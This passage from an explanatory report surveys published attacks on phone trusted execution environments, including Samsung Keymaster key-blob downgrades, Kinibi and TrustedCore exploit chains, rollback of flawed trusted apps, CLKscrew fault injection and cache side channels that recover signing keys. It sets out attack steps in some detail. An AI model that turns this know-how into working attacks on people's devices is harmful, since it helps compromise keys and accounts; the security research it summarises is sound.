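Shakevsky and colleagues did not demonstrate this first step. They unlocked their own S9, S10 and S21 with a common rooting tool, which permanently marks a Samsung phone as modified. A real attacker would want to avoid this mark, because Keymaster reports some of the phone's security settings to outside services. The researchers cite published attacks that take over Android without changing these settings.

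Flaws that could help with this first step keep appearing. In its January 2026 security bulletin, Samsung listed a flaw in the PROCA kernel driver that could let a local attacker run code. The driver is connected with Samsung's Knox security software. Security Affairs' *Samsung KNOX Kernel UAF Exposes Millions of Galaxy Devices* describes the work of researchers who remarked that protections can themselves give attackers more to attack.

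In March 2021, Samsung (2021) told business customers that an attacker who exploited a flaw in Android would also have to break through TrustZone's stricter protections to steal sensitive data. Two months later, the Tel Aviv researchers reported an attack that required only access to Android. TrustZone still blocked access to the secure world's memory, but the researchers could recover keys from Keymaster's blobs.

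### Stolen logins and intercepted keys

Copying a key lets an attacker use it without meeting the conditions Keymaster enforces. Someone who controls Android can already have Keymaster sign or decrypt data, but Keymaster can require a recent fingerprint or passcode, or require the owner to confirm a message on a protected screen. Google had suggested using this confirmation screen to approve insulin injections. A border officer or a thief who had the phone briefly could also copy its keys and use them later.

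The researchers demonstrated this with FIDO2 WebAuthn, a standard that lets people log in to websites with a key instead of a password. When the owner registers with a site, the phone creates a pair of keys and sends the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and Keymaster signs it with the private key after the owner gives a fingerprint or passcode. Logging in should therefore require both the phone and its owner.

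On a Galaxy S10, the researchers ran an unmodified sample app from StrongKey, a company that makes FIDO2 software, and registered it with the company's demonstration server. During registration, they forced Keymaster to use the old blob format and then recovered the private key. A second app, altered to use the copied key, logged in to the server and approved a sample purchase without the owner's confirmation. On the S10 and later phones, the attacker must already control Android when the owner registers with a site, while on the S9 existing registrations were also at risk.

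The server could not detect the weakness. During registration, Keymaster supplies an attestation, a signed certificate stating that the key comes from secure hardware. This was true, because Keymaster had created the key in the secure world. The certificate does not specify how Keymaster wraps the key. It does include the version of the phone's security updates, but this would not have helped, because the same version of Keymaster could produce both sound and weak blobs.

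Google's Secure Key Import, which lets a company send a secret key to a customer's phone, failed for a related reason. The phone creates a key pair and sends the public key with its attestation. The company encrypts the secret with that public key, and Keymaster decrypts it in the secure world and wraps it for storage. On the S9, the researchers could recover the secret from the wrapped blob. Newer phones did not let an import request specify the old format, so the researchers instead downgraded the pair's private key and used it to decrypt the secret on its way to Keymaster. They demonstrated this on the S10 and S21.

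Google Pay used Secure Key Import for some of its keys. The researchers did not attack Google Pay itself.

### Patches and Samsung's response

Shakevsky and colleagues reported the S9 flaw to Samsung in May 2021 and the downgrade attack in July. Samsung rated both as high severity. Its August patch stopped callers from choosing the initialization vector on the S9 and several cheaper phones and tablets. In October, Samsung removed the old key blob format from phones sold with Android 9 or later, including the S10, S20 and S21.

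An update was enough to fix this because the mistakes were in Keymaster's code and the device key had never leaked. But an update does not protect a key that someone has already copied. The owner would have to replace that key at every site or service that accepts it.

Shakevsky and colleagues put the number of affected devices at about 100 million, citing Wikipedia's list of best-selling phones. The figure is therefore a rough count of phones sold and doesn't measure how many were attacked. OpenCVE's *CVE-2021-25444* (2021) lists the S9 flaw's public severity score as 5.5 out of 10, or medium, which is lower than one would expect from Samsung's rating. Such scores account for the access an attacker needs beforehand, which was considerable in this case.

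### The 2019 attack on Kinibi

Peterlin, Adamski and Guilbon had attacked Kinibi, the trusted OS on Samsung's older Galaxy S7, in a very different way. They had to take over one part of the secure world after another.

The attack started with SEM, a trusted app that performs cryptographic operations. SEM had the same kind of buffer overflow that Beniamini had found in Widevine. Samsung had fixed the app, but the phone would still load the old version.

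From SEM, they could send requests to a secure driver, a trusted app that has extra rights and gives other apps controlled access to hardware. Some of Kinibi's secure drivers accept requests only from approved apps. They chose VALIDATOR, which accepted requests from SEM and had a similar buffer overflow.

With control of the driver, the researchers could request that Kinibi give them direct access to regions of physical memory. Drivers make such requests for legitimate reasons, but Kinibi also granted access to the secure monitor's memory. The researchers changed one of the monitor's functions and called it, which let them run their own code at level 3.

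Newer versions of Kinibi had a list of forbidden memory regions that included the monitor. While preparing their talk, the researchers found that the list left out Kinibi's own memory. Quarkslab's *A Deep Dive into Samsung's TrustZone Part 3* explains that a driver could therefore open Kinibi's memory, erase the list and reach the monitor as before. Exploitation was also easier because Kinibi loaded programs at the same addresses every time, whereas many operating systems vary these addresses so that an attacker has to find them first.

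In this attack, Peterlin and colleagues read a master key through the monitor and switched off the signature checks on trusted apps, so that the phone would run their own programs in the secure world. Shakevsky and colleagues could do neither with their attack on Keymaster, but it required no control of the secure world and was enough for someone who only wanted the key to a victim's account.

The two attacks also call for different defences. Varying the memory addresses or checking lengths properly would have made the Kinibi attack harder, but would not have affected the Keymaster attack, because Keymaster worked as programmed. Shakevsky and colleagues argue that flaws like those they found would persist even in a memory-safe programming language, which prevents errors such as buffer overflows.

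Samsung patched each Keymaster flaw in about three months but took much longer to repair the second Kinibi flaw. Quarkslab reported the Kinibi flaw on 23 July 2019, and Samsung released patches between February and June 2020, depending on the processor. Samsung said it had waited for fixes from the chip's supplier.

### TEEGRIS and Knox Vault

TEEGRIS, Samsung's successor to Kinibi, had a similar weakness. Keysight's *Breaking TEE Security Part 1* (2021) introduces an investigation into whether an attacker who already controlled Android on the S10 could compromise the secure world.

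After taking over a trusted app, the researchers found that TEEGRIS had a driver that let privileged trusted apps access physical memory. According to Keysight's *Breaking TEE Security Part 3* (2021), they used an app for protecting video signals to remove the hardware protection from the secure world's memory. They then changed the hypervisor's page tables so that Android apps could reach that memory. Samsung had fixed the flaws by the end of 2019.

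Samsung next moved the most sensitive secrets off the application processor. Knox Vault, which it introduced in some phones with the Galaxy S21, combines a secure coprocessor on the main chip with a separate secure storage chip. Samsung's *Knox Vault* describes sensors that detect unusual temperatures, voltages and laser light, and an encrypted connection between the two parts. Keys that apps create through Android's StrongBox feature are encrypted with a key unique to the vault, and Samsung claims they stay protected even if an attacker completely controls the application processor.

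Shakevsky and colleagues nevertheless recovered keys on the S21, among other phones. A vault protects only the keys that apps place in it, and the keys in their demonstrations were in TrustZone, where the S21's ordinary Keymaster still ran.

Samsung was still fixing memory errors in its trusted apps in 2026. The table lists five from 2025 and 2026, all of which an attacker needs high privileges in Android to exploit.

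| Published | Trusted app | Flaw | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Keymaster | Writes outside its assigned memory | 6.7 |
| July 2026 | fabricKeymaster | Data can change between check and use | 8.4 |
| September 2026 | Keymaster | Writes outside its assigned memory | 8.4 |
| September 2026 | KnoxVault | Buffer overflow | 7.1 |
| September 2026 | PROCA | Buffer overflow | 5.6 |

The two Keymaster entries, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-20937* (2025) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-21085* (2026), describe the same type of flaw and give the same ratings for access and damage. Their scores differ because the 2026 entry uses a newer version of the scale, so the difference doesn't show that Samsung's flaws became more serious. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21046* (2026) covers the July flaw, which lets an attacker run code, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-21093* (2026) covers the PROCA flaw.

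Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-21104* (2026) places the KnoxVault flaw in a trusted app and reports no flaw in the vault's own processor or storage chip. An attacker who exploited it could run code, but the vault's keys would remain out of reach if the vault works as Samsung describes. The entry is too short to confirm this. It also does not name the trusted OS on the affected phones, so it is unclear whether the flaw concerns TEEGRIS.

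### Would a published design have been safer?

Shakevsky and colleagues blame the flaws they found partly on secrecy. Samsung did not publish how Keymaster wrapped keys, so few outsiders could check it. They want academics and companies to develop an open standard for Keymaster together, and they claim in their conference slides that such a standard could have prevented all the flaws.

Tel Aviv University's *TAU Researchers Identified a Serious Security Flaw in Samsung's Galaxy Series* (2022) reports that Shakevsky, then a master's student, spent months extracting the code from the phones. Shortly before the university's announcement, hackers broke into Samsung's systems and leaked its code. Wool concluded that companies should publish such code themselves because it will leak eventually.

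The vector flaw is good evidence for publishing such designs. Cryptographers had warned for decades against repeating vectors, and a reviewer with a description of the format would probably have noticed that callers could choose the vector. The Keymaster in Google's Trusty, a trusted OS with published code, generates the vector itself, so callers cannot choose it. Huawei's secret design was worse than Samsung's. Other researchers found that its trusted OS protected keys with fixed keys written into the code, so the hardware added no protection.

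Outside evaluators can still check a secret design if the company shows it to them in confidence. Samsung's phones were certified under a security standard for mobile devices, and text inside Keymaster's salt refers to that standard, but the certification did not prevent the flaw. A separate security chip in the Galaxy S20 also had a simple buffer overflow despite its demanding certification, according to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021).

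An open standard probably would not have prevented everything. Google's software-only Keymaster had public code, yet researchers published a forgery attack on it in 2016. Samsung's engineers were also able to improve their design in private, adding the random bytes to the S10's format about two years before the Tel Aviv team reported anything. The downgrade was possible because they had failed to remove old code. A standard for wrapping keys might not have stopped them from leaving that code in place, although attestations that included the blob format would have let servers reject the weak keys.

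Secrecy slowed the researchers and presumably some attackers, but it gave little protection against determined ones, who could study the compiled code on any phone they bought. Peterlin and colleagues had only compiled code when they attacked Kinibi, yet they quickly found exploitable flaws with automated tests that send programs malformed requests.

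## How common flaws are in TrustZone software, and why old versions come back

Surveys of published flaws suggest that the attacks on Qualcomm and Samsung phones were typical, rather than exceptions found only because skilled people studied famous products for months. The same simple mistakes appear in TrustZone software from nearly every supplier. Many phones would also still load old versions of trusted apps with flaws that the maker had already fixed.

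### What 207 reports contain

Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, collected 207 reports of flaws from 2013 to mid-2018. Most concerned trusted software from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei and Nvidia, or OP-TEE, an open-source trusted OS that the engineering organisation Linaro maintains. The researchers took 124 reports from the CVE database, the main public register of security flaws, and the rest from Samsung's own list, research papers, other publications and OP-TEE's source code.

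They sorted 187 programming mistakes by type:

| Mistake | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted app fails to check data properly | 62 | 33% |
| Trusted OS fails to check data properly | 52 | 28% |
| Secure monitor or boot software fails to check data properly | 7 | 4% |
| Faulty memory protection | 32 | 17% |
| Faulty cryptography or other security mechanism | 11 | 6% |
| Wrong settings for a hardware device | 8 | 4% |
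| Programs interfere with each other when they run at the same time | 11 | 6% |
| Running time reveals secrets | 4 | 2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the flaws were failures to check data, like the two that Beniamini combined to extract Qualcomm's keys. The trusted OS had almost as many of these failures as the trusted apps did, so an attacker who breaks into a trusted app has a good chance of finding a second flaw to break into the OS.

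All large programs contain such mistakes, but ordinary operating systems have defences that make the mistakes harder to exploit. Cerdeira and colleagues found that most of these defences were missing or weak in the five systems. One defence is to load programs at random addresses. Only Qualcomm did this for trusted apps, and no system did it for the trusted OS itself. Qualcomm used about 9 bits of randomness, which gives roughly 500 possible positions, few enough to guess.

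Another defence is the stack cookie, a secret value that a buffer overflow overwrites before it reaches more important data. The program checks the value and stops if it has changed. Only Qualcomm's system used stack cookies. Huawei's was the only one that let programs run data as code.

Some designs also gave trusted apps more power than they needed. Qualcomm's trusted OS offered 69 system calls to every app, including one that gave access to any part of Android's memory. Trustonic's Kinibi reserved such access for drivers, but one Samsung driver accepted requests from 34 apps. An attacker who took over any of those apps could use the driver to take over Android.

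Cerdeira and colleagues rated 80 of the 124 CVE flaws (65%) as severe or critical, compared with 30% for Linux over the same period. They inferred that makers developed trusted software less carefully. However, the difference comes almost entirely from Qualcomm, which had 52 of the 53 critical flaws. Without Qualcomm, the share of severe or critical flaws falls to 28%. The researchers warn against ranking suppliers by these numbers, because Qualcomm may have reported its flaws more diligently.

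### What the counts miss

Closed code can hide many flaws. The CVE database had only three entries for OP-TEE, but Cerdeira and colleagues found 36 more flaws in its public source code and change history. If OP-TEE had been closed, they would have missed almost all of these in their survey.

The search method also affects the results. For *LightEMU* (2023), Shan, Nissankararao and colleagues searched the US government's vulnerability database and found 180 entries about TrustZone. They attributed 146 (81%) to trusted apps, and 34 to the trusted OS and hardware devices combined. This share is much higher than in the earlier survey, probably partly because the search terms included "trusted application" and "trustlet", another word for a trusted app. Samsung's flaws also made up more than half of the list, and 47 of the 180 entries were repeats. In both surveys, trusted apps had the most flaws,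 but the exact share is uncertain.

Both surveys count only flaws that someone had already found. To look for new ones, researchers usually want to run a program thousands of times and watch its memory. They cannot easily do this with a trusted app on a phone, because the secure world runs only signed code and Android cannot read its memory.

*TÄMU* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running trusted apps on an ordinary computer. When an app requests a service from the trusted OS, such as memory or a random number, a program intercepts the request and supplies the response. Many of these requests follow a standard from GlobalPlatform, an industry association, so one set of responses works for several trusted OSes.

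The apps also used 389 functions outside the standards. Writing substitutes for all of them would have taken too long, so the researchers calculated which ones blocked the most code. With only the standard functions, 39% of the code was reachable, and adding the ten most useful of the others raised this to 90%.

The researchers ran 67 trusted apps this way, from four trusted execution environments: Samsung's TEEGRIS, and MiTEE, Beanpod and T6, which run on phones with MediaTek processors. They then fuzzed 30 of the apps, sending each one large numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. Each app had five 24-hour runs. Fuzzing revealed 12 previously unknown flaws, and the researchers had noticed five more while building the system for running the apps.

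The 17 flaws were in 11 apps, eight of them from MiTEE, which Xiaomi uses. Mao and colleagues reproduced 11 of the flaws on real phones. They could not test five others because their phones did not support the apps, and the last, an overflow of only four bytes, did not cause a crash.

The researchers found no new flaws in Samsung's apps, although 16 of the 30 apps they fuzzed were Samsung's. One possible reason is that Samsung already had an emulator for testing trusted software. But the fuzzing also reached only 19% of the potentially reachable code in Samsung's apps, compared with 30% in MiTEE's. It used simple inputs and sent one request at a time, so it would have missed any flaw that appears only after a series of requests. They did not emulate or fuzz any apps from QSEE or Kinibi.

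### Huawei's TrustedCore

Huawei's system accounted for just four of the 207 reports. In the same year as that survey, *Unearthing the TrustedCore* (Busch, Westphal and Müller, 2020) described serious weaknesses throughout TrustedCore, Huawei's trusted OS at the time. The researchers worked mainly on the P9 Lite, a popular phone from 2016.

The worst weakness was in Keymaster, which protected key blobs with two keys, one for encryption and one for detecting changes. Huawei had hardcoded both, so anyone who extracted them from one copy of Keymaster could decrypt the blobs of every phone with the same version. Qualcomm had derived these keys from each phone's device key, so Beniamini had to attack every phone separately.

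Busch and colleagues obtained Keymaster from 73 firmware versions released between July 2015 and April 2018, and all of them had a fixed encryption key. An attacker who had copied the storage of a phone running one of these versions could use other computers to guess the owner's passcode, without first breaking into the phone's secure world.

Huawei encrypted trusted apps to keep some of its code secret. The program that loaded them needed a private key to decrypt them, and Huawei had disguised this key inside a complicated calculation. The researchers recovered the key without having to understand the calculation, by copying that part of the program to a computer and running it. They did this with 22 firmware versions and got the same key each time.

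The fixed keys in Keymaster also gave Busch and colleagues a way into the secure world. Keymaster was meant to reject any blob it had not made itself, but anyone with the keys could forge one that passed the check. They suspected that Huawei had tested the code that ran after this check less thoroughly, and they found a buffer overflow there.

TrustedCore on this phone had stack cookies and random addresses, which Cerdeira and colleagues had not found on the older P8 Lite, but neither was effective. The cookie always had the same value, so an attacker could overwrite it with a correct copy. Apps had few possible addresses and restarted at the same one after a crash, so an attacker could keep guessing.

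After taking over Keymaster, the researchers used a system call that gives apps access to physical memory. TrustedCore checked the requested address only if the app set an option, which an attacker could leave off. The researchers took control of the trusted OS through this call, which could also open the secure monitor's memory. They saw no reason for Keymaster to have such access.

Huawei told the researchers that it already knew about all the flaws and had fixed them in updates in November 2019 and January 2020. Its newer phones use a different trusted OS, iTrustee. Outsiders have had less chance to examine iTrustee, because Huawei stopped letting owners unlock their phones' bootloaders in 2018 and began to encrypt its firmware. Mao and colleagues had to leave it out of their study of trusted apps for this reason. A low number of published flaws in iTrustee would therefore be weak evidence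 that it is secure.

### Requests that trusted apps misunderstand

A trusted app receives requests from a system it cannot inspect, so it can treat the data in a request as the wrong type or attribute the request to the wrong program.

Under the GlobalPlatform standard, a request has up to four parameters. Each is either a plain number or a reference to a block of memory, and a label specifies which. The system can check that a memory reference points to a permitted place, but a plain number needs no such check. The labels come from Android, so an attacker can choose them. If a trusted app expects a memory reference and does not check the label, an attacker can send a number instead, which the app will use as an address. The attacker may then be able to make the app read or overwrite its own secrets.

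In their 2024 study *GlobalConfusion*, Busch, Mao and Payer blame the standard for this because it leaves the check to each app's programmer. They wrote a program that searches compiled code for missing checks and used it on 14,777 trusted apps from five vendors. It confirmed nine known flaws and found 14 new critical ones. It also found ten that vendors had fixed without announcing, which is another reason public counts are too low.

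The researchers proposed an addition to the standard that would enforce the check, and showed that it worked in OP-TEE. Programmers were still forgetting the check in 2026, when three of the 17 flaws Mao and colleagues reported were of this type.

Confusion about the sender arises when several Android programs use the same trusted app. The app may store data for one of them and return an ID number for retrieving it later. Often, the trusted app or trusted OS checks only the number, not which program is using it. A malicious program that guesses or obtains the number can read or change another program's data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined QSEE, Kinibi and OP-TEE in *MATEE* and found that none fully prevented this.

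Their solution, MATEE, uses pointer authentication, a feature of newer Arm processors that calculates a short code from a number, a secret key and some additional information. In MATEE, that information identifies the program that made the request. MATEE attaches the code to the ID number and checks it each time a program uses the number. If another program tries to use the number, the code does not match, and MATEE shuts that program down.

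MATEE slowed the researchers' tests by an average of 2.19% and added 984 lines to the code that must be trusted. They built it on OP-TEE and ran it on a simulator and a development board, not on a commercial phone. MATEE relies on Android's kernel to identify the sender, so it can protect Android programs from each other but not from an attacker who controls the kernel. TrustZone is supposed to withstand that kind of attacker.

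### How a repaired flaw comes back

An update normally replaces a faulty trusted app with a repaired one. But trusted apps are files in Android's storage, which Android passes to the trusted OS when it needs them, and old versions remain available in old firmware. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Downgrade Attack on TrustZone*, describe how an attacker can take advantage of this:

1. The attacker gains control of Android through some other flaw.
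2. The attacker replaces the repaired trusted app with an older version that has a known flaw.
3. The trusted OS checks the old version's signature, which is still valid.
4. The old version runs in the secure world, and the attacker exploits the known flaw.

The Nexus 5, Nexus 6, Galaxy S7 and Huawei Mate 9 all accepted old trusted apps in tests. Loading the old Widevine app on an updated Nexus 6 brought back the flaw that Beniamini had used. The Nexus 5 even accepted older versions of its trusted OS and bootloader. Beniamini independently described the problem in QSEE and Kinibi in the same year.

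The usual remedy is a rollback counter. Each trusted app has a version number in the signed part of its file, and the phone records the highest number it has accepted in storage that Android cannot alter. The phone refuses any version with a lower number. This works only if the maker raises the number when it fixes a flaw; otherwise the phone still accepts the flawed version. Qualcomm's software had such a number in 2017, but Chen and colleagues found that it was zero in most firmware.

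Phone makers gave several reasons for not fixing the problem: a fix would take too much work on older phones, some owners want to reinstall old software, and an attacker would need other flaws as well. The last point is true, but the secure world is meant to protect secrets even after an attacker has taken over Android.

Seven years later, Busch, Mao and Payer, in *Spill the TeA*, measured how often phone makers used the counters. They collected 1,330 firmware versions for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together sold more than 65% of Android phones. The firmware contained 35,541 copies of trusted apps. They identified 37 publicly known flaws and checked whether the latest firmware for each phone would block the affected app versions.

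| Trusted OS | Phone models | Counter increases | Models that accept an app with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| QSEE | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| Kinibi | 15 | 22 | 15 |
| TEEGRIS | 10 | 155 | 6 |
| Beanpod | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 51 | 190 | 29 |

Samsung made all 190 increases to rollback counters, and only 22 of them blocked a version with a publicly known flaw. The other four makers never raised a counter. Beanpod had no such counter.

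The true number of exposed models is probably higher than 29. For 16 of the other 22, the researchers knew of no flawed app to look for, and the makers of those 16 did not use counters. The researchers also knew of no flaws for the Redmi Note 11, but the phone loaded every old app they tried.

Busch and colleagues confirmed the danger on phones with the latest updates. A Galaxy S10 loaded seven flawed apps and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A loaded nine, and the researchers took control of one app on each phone. The app they exploited on the Redmi came from another model and had never been part of that phone's software, but the phone still loaded it. Deleting a flawed app from new firmware is therefore not enough to protect a phone, since an attacker can supply a copy.

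Raising a counter on only some models can even help attackers. Samsung fixed a critical Widevine flaw on several phones but raised the counter only on the Galaxy A10. Anyone who compared the firmware could have guessed that the old version had a serious flaw, and could then have loaded it on the S10, S20 or A40. Samsung was also often late. When it did block a flawed version on phones with TEEGRIS, it did so an average of 245 days after the flaw became public.

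Samsung had told Chen and colleagues that phones from the Galaxy S8 onwards had a fix, but researchers in the later study loaded flawed apps on the S9 and S10. Samsung began raising counters regularly with the S21 and S22. It told the researchers it could not do the same for the older phones they had reported because this would require a huge update. Those phones can therefore receive repaired apps but cannot reliably block the flawed versions.

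Google chose a simpler solution for the Pixel 6 and later Pixels. On these phones, trusted apps are part of the signed firmware rather than separate files, so an attacker cannot replace one with an older version. The disadvantage is that other companies cannot supply trusted apps separately.

Rollback was still a problem at the end of 2025. *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual hacker congress, describes missing rollback protection as widespread and includes live demonstrations of attacks.

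### Designs that limit the damage

Counters and better checks make it harder to take over a trusted app or the trusted OS. Two research projects instead try to limit what an attacker can reach afterwards.

Cerdeira and colleagues designed ReZone to keep the trusted OS out of memory it does not need. It divides the secure world into zones, each with access only to its own resources. An attacker who took over the trusted OS in one zone could not then control Android, the secure monitor or the other zones. ReZone needs no new hardware on many chips, but makers would have to adapt it to each type of chip and reorganise their trusted software. It also cannot protect a key from a flaw in the app that holds it, so it would not have prevented the attack on Samsung's Keymaster.

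ASTER, the design by Kuhne and colleagues, protects Android and its security services from each other. It puts each service in a sandbox whose memory Android and the secure world cannot read, and the service cannot read theirs. ASTER enforces this with Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, which lets the processor divide memory among more than two worlds. The main drawback is that ASTER requires new hardware, because an update cannot add this feature to a processor that lacks it.

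Both teams built prototypes, but neither design is known to be in use on any phone on sale.

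## Attacks through power, clock speed and timing

Correct code can still leak a secret because it runs on a physical chip. The chip draws slightly more power for some values than for others, and a program may take longer or use different parts of memory depending on its data. In a side-channel attack, an attacker measures these differences and works out the data from them. Correct code can also produce wrong results, because a processor calculates reliably only within a certain range of voltages and clock speeds. In a fault attack, an attacker deliberately disturbs the processor to cause an error they can exploit.

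Such attacks used to require laboratory equipment and the device in hand. Researchers have since carried out both kinds on TrustZone using only software.

### How CLKSCREW caused errors in TrustZone

Phones constantly adjust their processor's voltage and clock speed to save energy. Power consumption is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. Android's kernel chooses both values and sets them through circuits called regulators.

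In *CLKscrew* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo used this control to attack TrustZone on a Nexus 6, the model from which Beniamini had extracted Keymaster's keys. They needed control of Android's kernel but not physical access to the phone.

A processor consists of storage cells with other circuits between them. At each tick of the clock, every cell captures the value that has reached its input. The result is correct only if the signal arrives in time:

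time between ticks ≥ cell time + path time + setup time + *K*

The path time is how long a signal takes to cross the slowest route between two cells. The cell and setup times are how long the cells need to pass on and accept a value, and *K* is a constant for the chip. At the Nexus 6's advertised top speed of 2.65 GHz, the total must fit within 0.38 billionths of a second. A faster clock shortens the time available, and a lower voltage lengthens the path time. If the signal arrives late, the second cell keeps its old value, which may be a 0 where there should be a 1.

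The Nexus 6 normally used one of 15 approved combinations of voltage and clock speed, but its regulators did not enforce them, so the kernel could choose settings that made the phone freeze or restart. Tang and colleagues avoided crashing their own program by running it on one core and the trusted app on another. Each core had its own clock, so they could briefly speed up the trusted app's core without affecting theirs.

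TrustZone did not prevent attacks through a core's voltage and clock speed because it controls access to memory and hardware devices, while those settings are the same whether the core is running the secure world or the normal world.

### A key and a forged signature

In their first demonstration, the researchers recovered a 128-bit AES key from a trusted app. They had the app decrypt the same data twice, once normally and once with an error in a single byte partway through the ten rounds of 128-bit AES decryption. How the error spreads through the remaining rounds depends on the key, so only a few keys are consistent with both results.

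Causing a suitable error took an average of 20 attempts. An ordinary computer then took 12 minutes to narrow the 2¹²⁸ possible keys to about 3,650, few enough to try one by one.

The researchers had no access to a real trusted app that used AES in this way, so they wrote one from a textbook description and loaded it through an old TrustZone flaw. The demonstration shows that errors triggered from Android can reveal a key in the secure world, but it does not show that any commercial app was equally easy to attack.

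The second demonstration is stronger evidence because it targeted the phone's own check on trusted apps. This check used RSA signatures, which depend on a public number *N*, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can forge signatures, but factoring an *N* of this size is not feasible.

Tang and colleagues avoided factoring the real *N* by causing an error while the phone was rearranging the bytes of *N* in memory, which left the phone with a slightly different number. A number altered at random is rarely the product of two large primes and may be much easier to factor. For example, 8,633 is 89 × 97, but changing one digit to make 8,673 gives 3 × 7 × 7 × 59. Once the researchers had the factors of an altered *N*, they could calculate a signature that the phone would accept if the same error happened again.

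The vulnerable step lasted about 65,000 clock cycles in a check that took more than a billion. To find the right moment, they monitored traces that the secure world left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both worlds share. They altered *N* in 1,153 of 6,000 attempts and produced 805 different numbers, 38 of which they could factor. They chose one of these and put their signature into a copy of the Widevine app. The error they needed then occurred about once in 65 attempts.

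An attacker who can do this does not need an old trusted app with a known flaw. Rollback counters would not stop the attack, because the attacker can sign a new app with any version number.

### Why CLKSCREW was a design flaw

The design mistake was to give Android control over the conditions under which the secure world runs. Tang and colleagues write that the cause was not a hardware or software bug. The regulators followed the kernel's instructions, and the signature check was correct for a processor that calculates correctly. The researchers could also push the regulators of the Nexus 6P and the first Pixel past their approved settings until the phones became unstable, but they did not attack TrustZone on those models.

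Hardware limits are the obvious remedy, but they are difficult to set. Engineers learn a chip's limits only by testing it after manufacture, and the limits vary even between chips of the same design. Phone makers also use the same regulator with different processors. Separate limits on voltage and speed would not be enough, because a voltage and a speed that are each safe on their own can cause errors together.

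Software could perform each sensitive calculation twice and compare the results, but this takes more time and energy. It could also add random delays, but an attacker who follows the program through the cache can partly compensate for them. The companies that Tang and colleagues informed reproduced the fault within three weeks and began working on mitigations.

Graphics processors, including those used for AI, can have the same weakness. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) reports that fault attacks on them often use voltage and clock speed controls that software can access.

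### Signing keys recovered through the cache

Tang and colleagues used the cache only to time their attack. In *Hardware-Backed Heist*, Ryan (2019) used traces left in the processor's shared memory structures to recover a complete signing key from Qualcomm's Keymaster on a Nexus 5X. He needed control of Android's kernel but did not run any code in the secure world.

The key was for ECDSA signatures. For each one, Keymaster chooses a new random number *k* and calculates two values, *r* and *s*. It calculates *r* from *k* alone. If *m* is a number derived from the message and *x* is the private key, then:

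*s* = *k*⁻¹(*m* + *rx*)

The calculation uses remainders after division by a fixed public number. Everyone can see *m*, *r* and *s*, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find the key:

*x* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *m*)

Each signature has a different *k* but the same *x*, so an attacker who knows only a few bits of *k* for each of many signatures can look for the one *x* that fits them all. If four of the 256 bits are known each time, the attacker needs at least 64 signatures in theory and, according to Ryan, around 80 for reliable recovery.

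Ryan obtained the bits with a method called Prime+Probe. An attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, lets the trusted app run briefly, and then checks whether any of that data is gone. If so, the app must have used memory that shares that part of the cache. The attacker learns which part of the cache the app used but not what it stored there. Ryan applied the same method to the branch predictor, where the processor records which way a program went at earlier decision points.

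Qualcomm's programmers had anticipated attacks of this kind. While processing *k*, Keymaster repeatedly looked up one of eight entries in a table, and the choice of entry would reveal bits of *k*. To hide the choice, the code read all eight entries each time, starting at a random one, and discarded seven. But the instructions that marked which entry to keep took a different path for that entry, which left a trace in the branch predictor. Ryan combined this trace with the order in which Keymaster read the table, which he could see in the cache. This gave him the first three bits of *k*, and a similar decision later in the code revealed the last bit.

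To see such brief events, Ryan used a second core to interrupt Keymaster thousands of times per signature, which slowed signing to about four seconds. He collected 12,000 signatures in 14 hours but got all four bits from only 102, and the bits from two of those were wrong. His program therefore tried random sets of 84 from the 102, each with about a 3% chance of containing no errors. The fifth set produced the key, after about two minutes of calculation.

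An attacker with the key could sign in elsewhere as the phone's owner, as with the keys that Shakevsky and colleagues recovered from Samsung phones. But the attack required requesting thousands of signatures. Limiting the key's use or requiring a fingerprint check for every signature would have slowed it greatly.

Here the fault was in the code, which produced valid signatures but had branches that depended on a secret. Qualcomm could therefore fix it with an update that replaced those branches with instructions that run the same way for every value. Ryan found that the Pixel XL used the same method of calculation without these branches, so it did not have the weakness.

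Qualcomm confirmed that 35 chipsets were affected. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2018-11976*, lists products for cars, watches and network equipment as well as phones. Ryan reported the flaw in March 2018. Qualcomm had distributed a fix to phone makers by October, and the flaw became public in April 2019 after six months of recertification.

The Nexus 5X's last firmware also cleared the branch predictor whenever the processor switched worlds, which stopped this version of the attack. Ryan thought this was a response to Spectre, a family of processor attacks that became public in 2018. The firmware did not clear the caches, and he could still monitor them.

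### The device key of an iPhone 4

An attacker who has the phone can measure the chip directly. In *Let's Take it Offline* (2021), Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues extracted the device key from an iPhone 4, a model that predates the Secure Enclave. They describe this as the first publicly reported physical side-channel attack on an iPhone.

The researchers used a known flaw in the Boot ROM to load their own program, which had the chip's AES hardware decrypt as much data as they liked with the device key. They removed a metal cover, placed a small probe over the chip, and recorded the chip's electromagnetic radiation during each decryption.

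AES hardware stores an intermediate result after each round, replacing the previous one. The radiation varies slightly with the number of bits that change. The researchers guessed the key one byte at a time. For each of the byte's 256 possible values, they calculated how many bits would have changed in every decryption and compared these predictions with the recordings. The correct value matched best. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, so this method tests 32 × 256, or 8,192, values instead of 2²⁵⁶ complete keys.

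The measurements were noisy because the iPhone 4's main memory sits on top of the processor, so the probe could not get close and the signal was extremely weak. The researchers recorded 500 million measurements in about two weeks and spent another week analysing them. Some bytes required about 30 million measurements and others 270 million. Measuring the chip's power supply instead worked little better and required removing parts from the circuit board.

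An attacker who has the device key can test passcodes on graphics cards instead of on the phone. Trying every eight-digit code would take 92 days on the phone at Apple's intended speed, but takes less than three hours on two graphics cards. Trying every ten-digit code would take 25 years on the phone, but takes 24 days on one card. Extracting the key took three weeks, so the whole attack is faster than guessing on the phone only for codes of eight digits or more.

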